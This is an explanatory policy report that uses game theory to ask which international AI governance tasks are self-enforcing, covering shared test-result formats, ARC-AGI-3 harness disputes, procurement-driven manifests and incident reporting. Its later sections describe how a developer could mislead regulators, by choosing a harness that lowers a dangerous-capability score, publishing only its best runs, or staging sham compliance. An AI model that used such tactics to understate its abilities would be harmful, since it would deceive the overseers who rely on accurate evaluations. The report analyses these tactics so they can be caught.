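# AI governance tasks with self-enforcing incentives

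## What makes a rule self-enforcing, and how can an AI task be tested for it?

AI governance is the body of laws, standards and agreements with which governments and companies try to steer how people build and use artificial intelligence. Much of it has to work between countries, where no court or police force can make a government comply. Some international rules hold anyway, because a party that breaks them hurts itself. A rule is self-enforcing when each party does best by following it, given that the others do, even without outside punishment. Proposals for international AI governance include common formats for testing models, incident reports, marks on AI-generated content, registers, and conditions on the supply of chips and cloud computing. These proposals differ widely in how much policing they would need. Radio provides the simplest example of a rule that needs none.

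### Two stations, two channels

Two radio stations, A and B, are within range of each other and have two channels to choose from. If they broadcast on different channels, each earns 3 (in audience, advertising or whatever else it cares about). If they broadcast on the same channel, their signals make each other unusable and each earns 0. They agree that A will take channel 1 and B will take channel 2. A earns 3 if it stays on channel 1 and 0 if it moves to channel 2. B faces the same comparison, so neither station moves and nobody has to watch them.

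This is a coordination game, in which each party wants to match what the others do, so an agreed choice holds without enforcement. Here the stations match a plan rather than a channel, and each wants to use its planned channel as long as the other does. If both stations tossed a coin for a channel, they would collide half the time and earn 1.5 on average. The plan doubles that, as would the opposite plan, with A on channel 2 and B on channel 1. An equilibrium is a pair of choices from which neither party gains by moving alone. This game has two, and the stations' only difficulty is choosing the same one.

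The political scientist Arthur Stein gave the standard account of such cases in international politics. *Coordination and collaboration* (Stein 1982) called them dilemmas of common aversions, because the parties share a wish to avoid some outcome, and concluded that coordination is "self-enforcing". *Why Nations Cooperate* (Stein 1990), which reprints the article, gives the example of air traffic control. Every control centre must have enough English speakers on duty to guide pilots who do not speak the local language, but a Mexican pilot may still speak Spanish to a controller in Madrid. The rule only has to guarantee that some common language is always available, and no airline gains by flying a crew that cannot talk to controllers.

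Stein writes that a party departing from such a rule "hurts only itself". This isn't quite true of the radio stations, since a station that moves onto its neighbour's channel brings the neighbour down to 0 as well. The harm to the neighbour helps to explain another of Stein's observations, that parties depart from a coordination rule publicly, never as secret cheating, and accept harm to themselves in order to force the other side into a different arrangement.

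Two stations could settle their plan by telephone, but the world's transmitters need a written record. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for telecommunications, keeps that record in the Master International Frequency Register. According to the ITU's *Guidance for Notification for terrestrial services*, governments must notify the agency of any frequency assignment that may cause interference to another country's stations or suffer interference from them. In return, an assignment that conforms to the rules gains international recognition, so under the ITU's regulations other governments must take it into account when they make their own assignments. A non-conforming assignment is recorded for information only. The register shows which channels are in use and settles who has a claim to them, and newcomers have a reason to avoid those channels because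 they want a clear signal themselves.

This logic does not apply to deliberate jamming. A station keeps off its neighbour's channel because it wants listeners, but a jammer wants the other side to lose its signal and has none of its own to protect there. Such jamming is fairly common. *Polish Institute Reports Continued GNSS Disruption Along Country's North Coast* (Parsonson, 2026) cites a count of major disruption to satellite navigation on 63% of days in August, and *Russia Has Been Jamming GPS from Space Since 2019* (Goward, 2026) describes how researchers in Texas and at Stanford traced powerful interference to particular satellites. In November 2026 Russia sought a seat on the ITU board that handles complaints about satellite interference (EconoTimes, *Russia Seeks ITU Posts With Influence Over AI and Satellite Complaints*, 2026), but did not win one (ComNews, *Без выигрыша*, 2026).

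Stein makes the point more generally by considering a party that cares only about its lead over the other, not about its own earnings. On separate channels the lead is 3 minus 3, or 0. On the same channel it is 0 minus 0, also 0, so such a party has no reason to keep to the plan. Coordination rules therefore stop working when rivals mainly want the other side to have less, rather than wanting something for themselves.

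### Two games in which the rule is harder to keep

Some rules require the parties to give something up. Suppose two AI developers each decide whether to keep a safeguard, such as a few months of extra testing before a release. If both keep it, each earns 3. If only one skips it, that developer earns 4 and the other earns 1. If both skip it, each earns 2.

If the other developer keeps the safeguard, a developer gets 4 by skipping it and 3 by keeping it. If the other skips it, the developer gets 2 by skipping and 1 by keeping. Each developer therefore skips, and both end with 2, although both would have got 3 if they had kept the safeguard. This is the prisoner's dilemma, in which each party gains by breaking a rule whatever the others do, but all are worse off if all break it than if all keep it.

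Each developer starts with a payoff of 2. Keeping the safeguard lowers a developer's own payoff by 1 and raises the other's by 2. Each therefore does best when the other keeps the safeguard and it does not, which is free riding. Mengesha (2026), in *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies*, finds the same structure in preparations for AI accidents. Because these have "diffuse benefits but concentrated costs", developers of frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time, systematically invest too little in them. Although the paper's title refers to coordination, this report classifies the problem as free riding.

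Stein explains that, unlike the radio register, agreements that address a prisoner's dilemma have to define cheating, make it observable, and assure each side that it will quickly detect cheating by the other. The arms control treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union had elaborate provisions of this kind. So did the International Coffee Agreement, under which exporting countries divided up the market.

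The remaining game is an assurance game, or stag hunt, in which each party prefers to hold back only if the others do, though from outside it looks much like a prisoner's dilemma. Two developers each decide whether to hold back or race ahead. If both hold back, each earns 4. If both race, each earns 2. If only one races, it earns 3 and the other earns 0. A developer therefore does better by holding back if the other holds back (4 against 3), but by racing if the other races (2 against 0).

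Suppose two AI developers are in an assurance game with two equilibria, a good one where both hold back and earn 4 each, and a bad one where both race and earn 2 each. If only one races, it earns 3 and the other earns nothing. Racing is safer because it guarantees at least 2. If p is the probability that the other developer holds back, then holding back earns 4p on average and racing earns 3p + 2(1 − p), so holding back is better only when p is above two thirds.

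The three games are easy to compare by what a party earns from following the rule minus what it earns from breaking it.

| Game | Gain from following if the other follows | Gain from following if the other does not | Confidence in the other that a party needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radio channels (coordination) | +3 | −3 | above one half |
| Costly safeguard (prisoner's dilemma) | −1 | −1 | no level is enough |
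| Holding back (assurance) | +1 | −2 | above two thirds |

The rule to hold back is self-enforcing by the definition given at the start, since each party does best to follow it if the other does. Stein argues that in such cases, as long as each side knows the other's preferences, the two will converge on the outcome both like best and will need a treaty only for reassurance, if at all. Stein's example is extradition, where some states hand over fugitives on an informal promise that others will do the same, and some insist on a written agreement.

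That confidence seems hard to carry over to AI. Governments publish their extradition statutes, but a developer deciding whether to hold back has to judge what a rival is doing inside the rival's data centres. With these payoffs, a 60% chance that the rival is holding back is too low to justify doing the same. In *Global Consensus on Climate Change Is a Good Start*, the economist Scott Barrett notes that countries are tempted to free ride and, separately, that each may be unwilling to cut emissions without assurance that others will. Information about what others are doing can provide that assurance, but it doesn't change the incentives of a party that would rather free ride.

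Much of the disagreement over which game describes the race to build advanced AI is about the payoff to a developer that races alone. In the assurance game that developer earns 3, less than the 4 it would earn if both developers held back. If the 3 is raised to 5 and the other payoffs stay the same, the best reply to a rival that holds back is to race, and the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. *Why AGI is not like climate change* (act65, 2025), a personal essay on artificial general intelligence, takes roughly this second view of AI. It argues that overfishing and climate change also start as prisoner's dilemmas, but that cooperation becomes worthwhile in time because the damage becomes visible and the parties meet repeatedly. In AI, the essay argues, these forces are absent or too slow, and the reward for racing while others hold back is larger than any before it, though the essay does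 not measure that reward. Someone who expects the winner of a careless race to suffer from the result along with everyone else will put the payoff below 4 and see an assurance game.

Rivalry, like a large prize, strengthens the incentive to race. If each developer cares only about its lead, its payoff is 0 when both hold back or both race, 3 when it races alone and −3 when it holds back alone. Racing is then the best reply to whatever the other developer does. Neither has a reason to negotiate, because racing together is no longer worse for them than holding back together.

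### Strict and loose senses of the word

Scholars have used "self-enforcing" for more than the radio case. Stein contrasts his usage with that of the economist Lester Telser, for whom an agreement is self-enforcing if a party expects that breaking it will bring future losses. Even the costly safeguard can meet that standard. Suppose the two developers meet repeatedly, and each keeps the safeguard until the other skips it, then skips it in every later round. A developer that skips first gains 1 today (4 instead of 3) but loses 1 in every later round (2 instead of 3). Each developer therefore does at least as well by keeping the safeguard if it expects at least one more round on average, which is the case when the chance of another round is always one half or more.

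Stein does not count this as self-enforcing, because breaking the rule must hurt the violator immediately, and the harm must come from the breach itself, not from how others respond to it. Stein also doubts that repetition does much to make states follow a rule. States can disappear, so they cannot treat the game as endless, and the stakes are often so high that fear of exploitation determines what they do.

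Economists who study environmental treaties use "self-enforcing" even more loosely. *Self-enforcing regional vaccination agreements* summarises their approach. Countries decide whether to join a coalition, and the members then set their joint effort, which rises with the number of members. The members therefore reward a country for joining by doing more and punish it for leaving by doing less, though doing less hurts them too. The agreement is stable when no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining. Barrett points out in *International Cooperation and the International Commons* that every voluntary treaty has to be self-enforcing in this sense or fail, because nobody can force a sovereign state to take part. The term then describes a constraint on all treaties, so it no longer separates the easy rules from the hard ones.

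The strict sense is the more useful one for sorting tasks. It marks off rules that hold even if nobody ever retaliates.

### The fight over whose standard wins

A coordination rule can be easy to keep but very hard to agree on. Suppose channel 1 in the radio example reached more listeners than channel 2, so that the station on channel 1 earned 4, the one on channel 2 earned 2, and two stations on the same channel still earned 0. Once a plan was in place, neither station would move, because even the one on channel 2 would drop from 2 to 0 by switching. But before there was a plan, both would want channel 1, and each would have reason to stay on it and wait for the other to give way.

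Stein describes two kinds of rule that can resolve this, using cars at a crossroads as an example. One depends on who the parties are, so that Cadillacs drive on and Volkswagens wait, which Stein calls "coordination for the powerful". The other depends on circumstance, so that the car on the right goes first and everyone gets their way some of the time. Similarly, if the radio stations swapped channels every year, each would average 3.

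Countries often used the first solution for radio. Stein describes a practice close to squatters' rights, in which international meetings set aside bands for particular uses and countries then occupied and registered whatever frequencies were free. This worked until the bands filled, when some newly independent states found no good frequencies left. If a third station joins the example with two channels, it earns 0 whether it stays silent or broadcasts over one of the others, so the rule no longer restrains it. It may also hope that the other station will give up first. By the late 1970s, on Stein's account, some developing countries preferred a jammed band to silence, and they called for planned shares in place of first come, first served.

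The same dispute arose over satellites. According to Levin, critics of first come, first served argued that early arrivals shift costs onto developing countries that come later. Critics of planning replied that fixing shares in advance would keep technology from advancing.

In *Global Communications and National Power*, Krasner (1991) argues that the states in this history agreed on what they wanted to avoid but disagreed about which of several workable arrangements to choose. They were struggling over a point on the Pareto frontier, the set of arrangements that nobody can improve on without making someone else worse off. Krasner therefore thinks political scientists' usual explanation of international institutions, as remedies for bad equilibria like the one in the prisoner's dilemma, is the wrong model for communications. The allocation of radio frequencies caused little conflict before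 the 1970s. Then new technology and new claimants changed who gained from which rule, and relative bargaining power largely decided the outcome. Where power was very unequal and states did not agree even on basic principles, as with radio broadcasting and the observation of other countries from space, no common rules emerged and the stronger states did as they pleased.

Krasner accepts that rules were useful, since all parties would have been worse off without them. But a self-enforcing rule can still be unfair, and an observer can learn little about how parties came to accept it from how easily they keep it. Companies and countries would keep to a common format for AI test results just as they keep to a frequency plan. The one whose own format became the common one would save the cost of switching, and that saving alone is enough to cause a dispute over which format to adopt.

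### What states find easy

In *Coordination vs. voluntarism and enforcement in sustaining international environmental cooperation*, Barrett (2016) used simple game-theoretic models to examine when treaties can align a state's own interest with the common interest. States struggle to cooperate voluntarily and to enforce agreements to cooperate, but they "find it relatively easy to coordinate actions". Barrett adds that coordination may fall short of the ideal outcome but nearly always works better than the alternatives. The need to coordinate is sometimes obvious, though negotiators may have to think strategically to find it.

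These results come from models of environmental problems. They show what incentives certain payoffs create, so they apply to AI only where the payoffs are similar. In *The Paris Agreement*, a set of lecture slides on the climate accord, Barrett (2016) argued that negotiators had repeatedly treated climate change as a prisoner's dilemma while relying on voluntary contributions. Barrett contrasted this with the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty against chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Many of these chemicals are also greenhouse gases, and Barrett credits the treaty with cutting greenhouse emissions by four to five times the amount that the Kyoto Protocol, a climate treaty, aimed for but failed to achieve.

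Barrett calls Montreal a case of coordination, and here some care is needed. Countries do not naturally want to match one another in giving up useful chemicals. As *Earth stewardship* notes, the treaty worked in part through a threat to restrict trade with countries that stayed outside. Barrett's own earlier article explains what such a threat does. Once enough countries have joined, each remaining country prefers to join as well, so the decision to join resembles a coordination game. The duty inside the treaty, to supply something that benefits everyone, is still a prisoner's dilemma. The coordination in Montreal was built, and trade was the material. (Negotiators can also attempt this across agreements, making the benefits of one conditional on the duties of another, which is called linkage.)

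The earlier article also warns that the international problems that most need solving are often not coordination games. Barrett accepts some writers' observation that many international problems are of this type, but it does not follow, as they had inferred, that cooperation is not much of a challenge.

*A Problem-Solving Approach to International AI Governance* (2026), an essay in a law journal at the University of California, Davis, applies this kind of sorting to AI. It compares AI with earlier technologies to divide AI's problems into types of cooperation and coordination. It draws on the theory of rational institutional design, which holds that states shape institutions to fit the problems they face. The essay recommends narrow agreements on separate problems over one broad regime, partly because a narrower subject leaves governments less to bargain over. Its worked example is armed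 conflict, particularly autonomous weapons.

Sorting problems by type seems like the right method, but it only shows how much enforcement an agreement will need and doesn't provide that enforcement. Autonomous weapons are an example. A state that obeys a limit on them while its enemy breaks it may suffer serious harm, so this problem is much more like the burdensome safeguard than the radio channels.

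### A test for AI tasks

The comparison in the table can be turned into a test for any proposed rule. Three quantities matter to a party deciding whether to follow the rule.

- The compatibility benefit, C, is what the party gains from using the same format or rule as others. It grows with their number.
- The access benefit, A, is what the party gains because others withhold something, such as a market or a supply, from those outside the scheme.
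- The gain from not following, G, is the cost the party saves plus any lead it wins over rivals that do follow.

A party follows the rule when C + A is greater than G. If C alone is greater than G once the other parties follow the rule, the task is self-enforcing in the strict sense.

The radio stations pass easily because C is 3, while A and G are both 0. The costly safeguard fails. A developer benefits equally from the other's safeguard whether or not it keeps its own, so C is 0, while G is 1. Only an access benefit can close the gap. Suppose customers worth 1.5 refuse any developer that skips the safeguard. Keeping it is then the best reply whatever the other developer does, because it brings 3 rather than 2.5 if the other keeps it, and 1 rather than 0.5 if the other skips it.

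Because C grows with the number of users, whether a company gains by joining can change as a scheme spreads. Suppose adopting a common format costs a company 3 and each other user is worth 0.5 to it. With four other users, C is 2 and the company stays out, but with seven, C is 3.5 and it joins. The tipping point, the number of participants above which everyone still outside gains by joining, is six. An access benefit of 1 would lower it to four. A format can therefore be self-enforcing in the strict sense and still never get started, because the first few adopters lose by joining.

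The test can also mislead in the opposite direction. If a company would adopt a practice even with no other users, the practice will pass the test, but the rule has changed nothing. Similarly, states may comply with a treaty because it requires little of them. Stein sets such cases aside because parties need no agreement when each already does what the others would like.

Some tasks depend on a gatekeeper, a party that controls access to something others need and can refuse those who break the rule. The test then has to be run again on the gatekeeper, which usually loses something by refusing, most obviously a sale. In the safeguard example, the gatekeepers are customers who give up a product they would otherwise have bought. They will keep refusing if they gain by it, perhaps because an untested model exposes them to lawsuits. Otherwise, each customer will hope that the others refuse, and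 the prisoner's dilemma will only have moved from the developers to their customers. Barrett similarly requires that countries threatening a punishment under a treaty have an interest in carrying it out when the time comes. This is a real restriction, because the coalition that punishes a deserter by doing less also harms itself.

A further test is whether a party can follow the form of a rule while cheating on its substance. *The AI regulator's dilemma*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, says that joining a global AI agreement is not enough, and that developers should gain more from following its rules than from "secretly breaking them".

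The benefits of a rule give a party reason to comply only if a pretence of compliance might be exposed. Suppose honest compliance costs c and a convincing pretence costs a smaller amount, s. If nobody can tell the two apart, the honest party earns C + A − c and the pretender earns C + A − s, so the pretender does better however large the benefits, C + A, are. Now suppose there is a chance, q, that the pretence is exposed and the pretender loses the benefits. Honesty is then the better choice when q × (C + A) is greater than c − s. For example, if the benefits are 4, honest testing costs 2 and a sham costs 0.5, the chance of exposure must be above 37.5%.

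Radio avoids the problem because a station that registers channel 1 but broadcasts on channel 2 still gets the interference on channel 2. AI tasks will often be only partly self-enforcing. If a developer sends its test results in a file that breaks the common format, the recipient can't open it and the developer has wasted its effort. But a correctly formatted file will open even if the scores in it are invented.

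## Do shared formats for testing AI models pay for themselves?

Developers, researchers and governments test AI models by giving them a fixed set of tasks, called a benchmark, and scoring the answers. The software that presents the tasks, gives the model its tools and collects its answers is called a harness. A rule requiring test results to be written in a common format looks like it could be self-enforcing, since a result that nobody can compare with any other is of little use even to whoever paid for it. A rule might also require developers to publish their results or reach a certain score, but these requirements would be a much greater burden on them.

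### What a test record has to contain

A score is hard to interpret without knowing how the test was run. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of LLaMA 65B, an early model from Meta, which has reported scores of both 63.7 and 48.8 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The difference came from the harness, the software used to run the test.

To compare two scores, a reader needs to know exactly which tasks the testers used. Batzner and colleagues reran fourteen benchmarks from HELM, a harness developed at Stanford, on three models. On one benchmark, they could not compare their results with the official ones because the order of rows in the source data had changed, so the same selection procedure picked different examples.

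The record also needs to include the prompts, the tools and the number of attempts. A model that solves a task on 30% of its attempts will solve it at least once in five attempts 83% of the time (1 − 0.7⁵), so one tester could truthfully report 30% and another 83% for the same model.

The scoring rule matters just as much. Perplexity, for instance, measures how badly a model predicts a text, so lower is better. It equals e^(L/N), where L is the model's total prediction error and N is the length of the text. Some testers measure length in words and others in tokens, the fragments of words that models process. Llama-2-7B scores 5.47 by tokens and 8.79 by words, while OPT-6.7B scores 10.86 and 12.29. Llama's perplexity is therefore 50% lower than OPT's by tokens but only 28% lower by words.

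Finally, a reader needs the full log of what the model wrote. On one of the HELM reasoning tests, models from the Pythia family officially scored zero, and the log showed that their answers were blank. When Batzner and colleagues reran the test, the models did answer, and scored low but above zero. The fault was in how the original testers had served the models, and nobody could have found it from the score alone.

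### One model, two scores

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games in which the player gets no instructions and has to work out both the rules and the goal. In November 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100%, according to *Results*, the score list published by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark. That run used a setup adapted to OpenAI's models. On the standard setup it scored 70.3%, according to the ARC Prize announcement that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

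The two setups differ in what the model keeps between moves. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, which covers the previous version of the model, explains that the standard setup keeps only the notes the model chooses to write. The adapted setup also keeps the model's private reasoning from earlier moves, and condenses the history when it grows long. The previous version's best scores were 62.7% on the standard setup and 99.9% on the adapted one. At low reasoning effort, the gap was much wider, at 17.5% against 98.0%.

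OpenAI had complained about the standard setup before either model came out. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), it looked into the official score of 7.8% for an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found that the harness threw away the model's reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest moves once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old moves, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as much.

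Both kinds of score are correct. The standard setup compares models through the same minimal interface, and the adapted one measures a model with the features its developer built for it. But comparing a score from one setup with a score from the other is misleading. If GPT-5.6 Sol's official 7.8% is compared with GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% on the adapted setup, OpenAI's gain between models appears to be 92 points. On the standard setup the gain was 55 points, which is still very large.

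Mixing setups can even change which model comes first. The ARC Prize list ranks GPT-6.2 Astra (100%) ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 (97.72%). But Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026) reports that Fable scored 79% on the standard setup, almost nine points ahead of Astra. A buyer told only that Astra "scored 100%" would not know that the ranking depends on the setup.

*GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch announcement for the previous version, gave the 99.9% score in a sentence that did not mention the setup. ARC Prize published both scores on the same day, as The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* noted.

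### The formats in use

Three harnesses are widely used: HELM, the lm-evaluation-harness, and Inspect, which the UK government's AI Security Institute released in 2024. Each saves its results in its own format. EvalEval, a coalition of researchers, built the shared format that Batzner and colleagues describe. It stores each test run in a structured file, with fields for who ran the test, which model they tested, how they accessed it, the settings, the scoring and, optionally, every individual answer. About 150 researchers commented on the design.

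The coalition also wrote converters that translate files from all three harnesses. This avoids much of the dispute over which standard to adopt, because laboratories that use Inspect or HELM can keep doing so.

By May 2026 the coalition's public database held more than 200,000 results, covering 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks. These figures overstate adoption, because contributors can copy results from papers and public rankings for models whose developers have never used the format.

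Many of the records are also incomplete. The service or software that ran the model, which can change its answers, is missing or marked unknown in 98% of all rows. Even when Batzner and colleagues gave all 31 source formats equal weight, so that those with the most results didn't dominate, this field was filled in only 27% of the time, and temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are, only 23%. The designers accepted these gaps and kept the required fields to a minimum so that the database could include results that a stricter standard would exclude. As an agreement, the format has little depth, meaning that it hardly changes what anyone would have done anyway.

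Governments have reason to want more shared formats. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries and found most weaker in technical testing and verification than in institutions. Its contributors include Alibaba Cloud, Huawei, the British Standards Institution and researchers at Cambridge. The report calls for coordinated safety tests that yield "comparable, interpretable and reviewable evidence". A country with few testers of its own would gain the most from being able to read other countries' results.

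### Who gets the saving?

Testing is expensive enough for the saving to matter. Batzner and colleagues estimate conservatively that repeating the runs in their database would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars in computing alone. Newer tests cost far more per result. For a single benchmark, ARC Prize lists twelve runs of GPT-6 Astra, one for each combination of setup and reasoning effort, that cost about $359,000 in total.

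Now apply the previous section's test to each of the three possible rules.

Use of the common format is self-enforcing, in that no one has to threaten a laboratory to make it take part. A laboratory that already shares its results can convert them with almost no effort and then compare them with everyone else's, a benefit that grows with the number of users. But someone had to build the converters, and volunteers did much of that work. Batzner and colleagues call this kind of infrastructure a public good that "no single entity has sufficient incentive to build" alone.

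A laboratory gets the compatibility benefit of a shared format by reading others' results, so that benefit gives it no reason to publish its own. Suppose a laboratory spends $20,000 on a test that ten others would otherwise have to repeat. If it publishes the results, the others save up to $200,000 between them, and the laboratory saves nothing. It can read whatever the others put in an open database whether or not it contributes, so it doesn't need to publish to get their results. Laboratories can therefore free ride even when they all use the same coordination standard.

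Publishing test results may also harm whoever publishes them. Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the AI Trust Gap*, argue that a company that documents its system's weaknesses gives regulators, plaintiffs and competitors a guide to them, while a rival that keeps quiet does not. In return, the EvalEval database offers only visibility for benchmark creators and co-authorship for major contributors, which may be enough for an academic but probably not for a company with an embarrassing result.

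A shared format gives developers no incentive to follow a rule that a model must pass a threshold, such as refusing 99% of dangerous requests. If passing takes months of extra work, a developer saves those months by failing, however many others use the same format. As with the costly safeguard, this is a prisoner's dilemma unless somebody rejects the models that fail.

### A public buyer as the first mover

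*Position* (Wasi, Islam and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more ambitious format, the "AI risk manifest". This machine-readable file would accompany a system and list its intended use, training data sources, test results, energy use, known limits and legal categories. Governments would keep their own thresholds. In the paper's example, a system that sorts job applications has a ratio of 0.82 between the selection rates of different age groups, above the minimum of 0.80. A country that required 0.85 could use the same file to reject the system.

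Shared formats appeal to companies because a company would prepare its evidence once and reuse it everywhere. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) points to a collection of more than 1,400 AI and AI-related standards, and reports that companies do not know which ones to follow or whom to hire to check that they comply.

Still, a format with no users gives its first user nothing, and Wasi and colleagues set out six stages for getting past this point:

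1. Large public buyers, such as the US Department of Defense and European Commission agencies, refuse to buy AI software that comes without a manifest.
2. The big cloud companies build the format into their systems.
3. Open-source programmers write free tools, which bring the cost of compliance close to zero.
4. Smaller countries and regional blocs adopt the format because designing their own would cost more.
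5. The international standards bodies ISO and IEC ratify what is already common practice.
6. Specialists add modules for fields such as health care and finance.

They expect the first stage within one or two years, the second within about three, and formal ratification, if it happens, after four or five.

The paper presents this as voluntary convergence that needs no treaty, which fairly describes the later stages. But the first stage makes the manifest a "mandatory prerequisite" for a sale, so it relies on a gatekeeper, and the first developers adopt it for the access benefit. In the earlier example of a format that costs 3 to adopt, the first adopter has no other users to gain from, so the government contract must be worth more than 3 to it. Once eight companies have adopted the format, they gain enough from one another to keep using it without the government's demand, so the procurement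 requirement could in principle be temporary.

It is less clear whether the gatekeeper will keep insisting on a manifest. Suppose a ministry values the best model at 10 and the best model that comes with a manifest at 7. By insisting on the manifest, the ministry loses 3 in value, so it will be tempted to grant exceptions, above all to the leading developer, whose participation matters most. The requirement also puts little pressure on a developer that sells mainly to consumers.

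The precedent Wasi and colleagues choose, the software bill of materials, has the same structure. It is a machine-readable list of a program's components, which lets a buyer find out whether a newly discovered flaw affects the program. According to them, it became a standard requirement through a US executive order and the purchasing rules that followed, without a treaty. So a government can spread a file format by buying only from suppliers who use it. But a list of components is easier to verify than a claim about how an AI system behaves, because that behavior can change with a new prompt or a different group of users.

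The manifest would carry a digital signature, but Wasi and colleagues acknowledge that this proves only that nobody has altered the reported figures since the developer signed them, not that the developer tested the system on a fair sample. Without outside checks, they expect "compliance theater", so they want independent auditors to rerun the tests on the same data, which the manifest would identify by a digital fingerprint. Somebody has to pay those auditors, and each test they rerun reduces the savings from avoiding repeat tests.

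### Would buyers pay for a certificate?

If customers paid more for well-tested systems, developers would test without a government requiring it. The economist George Akerlof's "market for lemons" explains why customers may not pay more. Suppose a carefully tested system is worth 10 to a buyer, a careless one is worth 6, and careful testing costs the developer 3. If buyers can't tell the two apart and half the systems are careful, they will pay 8 for either. A careful developer then spends 3 on testing but gets the same price as a careless one. When careful developers stop testing, the price falls to 6.

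A certificate that buyers trusted would restore the difference of 4, which covers the testing and leaves up to 1 to pay the certifier. Papakonstantinou and colleagues make this case for independent certification, and point to health care, security and sustainability, where certificates already help buyers tell sellers apart. Customers in this example give up nothing by acting as gatekeepers, because they are choosing the product they prefer. That makes certification, at least in theory, more robust than a purchasing rule.

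The evidence that buyers would pay is thin. Papakonstantinou and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of 56 people working in venture capital, of whom 73% agreed that companies with stronger responsible-AI practices are likely to do better financially. Only 14% rated their own ability to assess AI risks as good. These are the opinions of a small group of investors, and they don't show what any customer has paid. Papakonstantinou and colleagues say that a company cannot currently command a premium for its spending on safety. They attribute this to the lack of a credible certificate, but customers may also not care very much about safety.

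Much depends on who suffers when a system fails. A hospital will pay for evidence that a diagnostic tool is accurate, because the hospital bears the cost of its errors. But if the danger is that a stranger uses the same model to design a weapon, the hospital gains almost nothing from a certificate that rules this out. The careful system is then worth no more to the buyer than the careless one, and even a perfectly credible certificate earns no premium. Voluntary certification therefore suits reliability and privacy much better than it suits the gravest risks. (Where the law makes a certificate a condition of selling at all, the incentive is an access benefit and doesn't depend on what customers want.)

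### Where the saving ends

A developer has a strong incentive to keep honest records for its own engineers, who would otherwise waste money repeating tests or pursuing apparent improvements that came only from a changed setting. It is tempted to be less honest when outsiders judge it by the score and it chooses the settings.

The dispute over ARC-AGI-3 is a borderline case. OpenAI advises people to compare models using tests run with its own recommended settings, because these best match real use. The argument is reasonable, but the settings also tripled OpenAI's score. ARC Prize replied that its official scores leave out such settings to keep the comparison fair, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. Each side had a defensible view of what to measure, as in the fights over radio channels. ARC Prize has since decided to report both setups, clearly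 labelled. A common format can do the same for any test. A developer that picks a favourable setting then has to do so in public, and its rivals have an interest in pointing it out.

In tests for dangerous abilities, developers may want low scores instead of high ones. If a high score on a hacking test would delay a release, a developer can lower the score by using a harness that discards the model's reasoning. At low reasoning effort, GPT-6 Astra's scores on the two ARC-AGI-3 setups were 80 points apart. A regulator that received only the lower score from a comparable hacking test would badly underestimate the model's abilities. The harness field may therefore be the most important one in the record for safety purposes, but a developer with something to hide would prefer to leave it blank.

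Choosing which runs to report is harder to catch. Suppose a model's true score is 60% and chance moves each run up or down with a standard deviation of 3 points. A developer that runs the test six times and publishes only the best run will report almost 64% on average, and every field in its record can be accurate. The EvalEval database gives each run its own identifier and doesn't let contributors overwrite old records, so conflicting results stay visible once submitted, but the five runs the developer withheld never enter the database. An outside tester that runs the benchmark itself, as ARC Prize does, can report every run, but someone then has to pay to repeat tests the developer has already run.

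## Who gains from reporting AI incidents in a common form?

Tests find only the problems that somebody thought to look for. Developers and governments learn about the rest when something goes wrong. In *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (2024), the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) defines an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to harm. The harm can be injury to people, disruption of critical infrastructure, a violation of rights, or damage to property, communities or the environment. An event that could plausibly lead to such harm is an AI hazard.

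To learn from one another's incidents, companies have to agree on which fields a report should contain, and then someone has to submit a report. People usually discuss both tasks together as "incident reporting", but the incentives for each are very different.

### The form and the report

Suppose eleven firms each have one incident they could report. A firm that reports loses 5 through liability and damaged reputation, while each of the other ten gains 1 because it can avoid the same mistake. The reporting firm gains nothing from its own report, since it already knows what happened.

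If all eleven firms report, each gains 10 from the others' reports and loses 5 by reporting its own incidents, for a net gain of 5. A firm that free rides while the others report gets the full 10. Whatever the others do, a firm is better off by 5 if it doesn't report, so this is another prisoner's dilemma.

Now suppose every firm describes incidents in its own way. Readers can't tell whether two reports concern the same fault, so each report is worth only 0.4 to each of the other ten firms, or 4 in total. A report costs 5 to send, so it isn't worth sending even for the group as a whole. A common form raises the total to 10, which makes reporting worthwhile for the group, but the sender still pays 5 and gains nothing.

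### When rivals share

Economists studied this problem in the early 2000s, when the US government was encouraging companies to share information about attacks on their computers. *Sharing information on computer systems security* (Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn, 2003) models firms deciding how much to spend on protection. A firm on its own spends until another dollar would prevent less than a dollar of losses. When firms share what they learn, some of each firm's spending also protects the others. For example, if each dollar one firm spends protects the other as much as 50 cents of the other's own spending, two firms that would each need to spend $10 alone can get the same protection by spending about $6.70 each.

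Firms in the model therefore spend less when they share information. They may end up better or worse protected, depending on how much they cut, but they are better off financially. But each firm would rather receive information than give it, so without some further incentive, firms back out of the sharing agreement and lose these gains.

Gal-Or and Ghose (2005), in *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information*, added competition for customers. In their model, better security attracts customers, but sharing risks leaking embarrassing information. Sharing and security spending reinforce each other, whereas in the earlier model sharing let firms spend less. Sharing is also worth more to larger firms and to firms whose products are close substitutes. The result for close substitutes is surprising, because close competitors seem the least likely to help each other.

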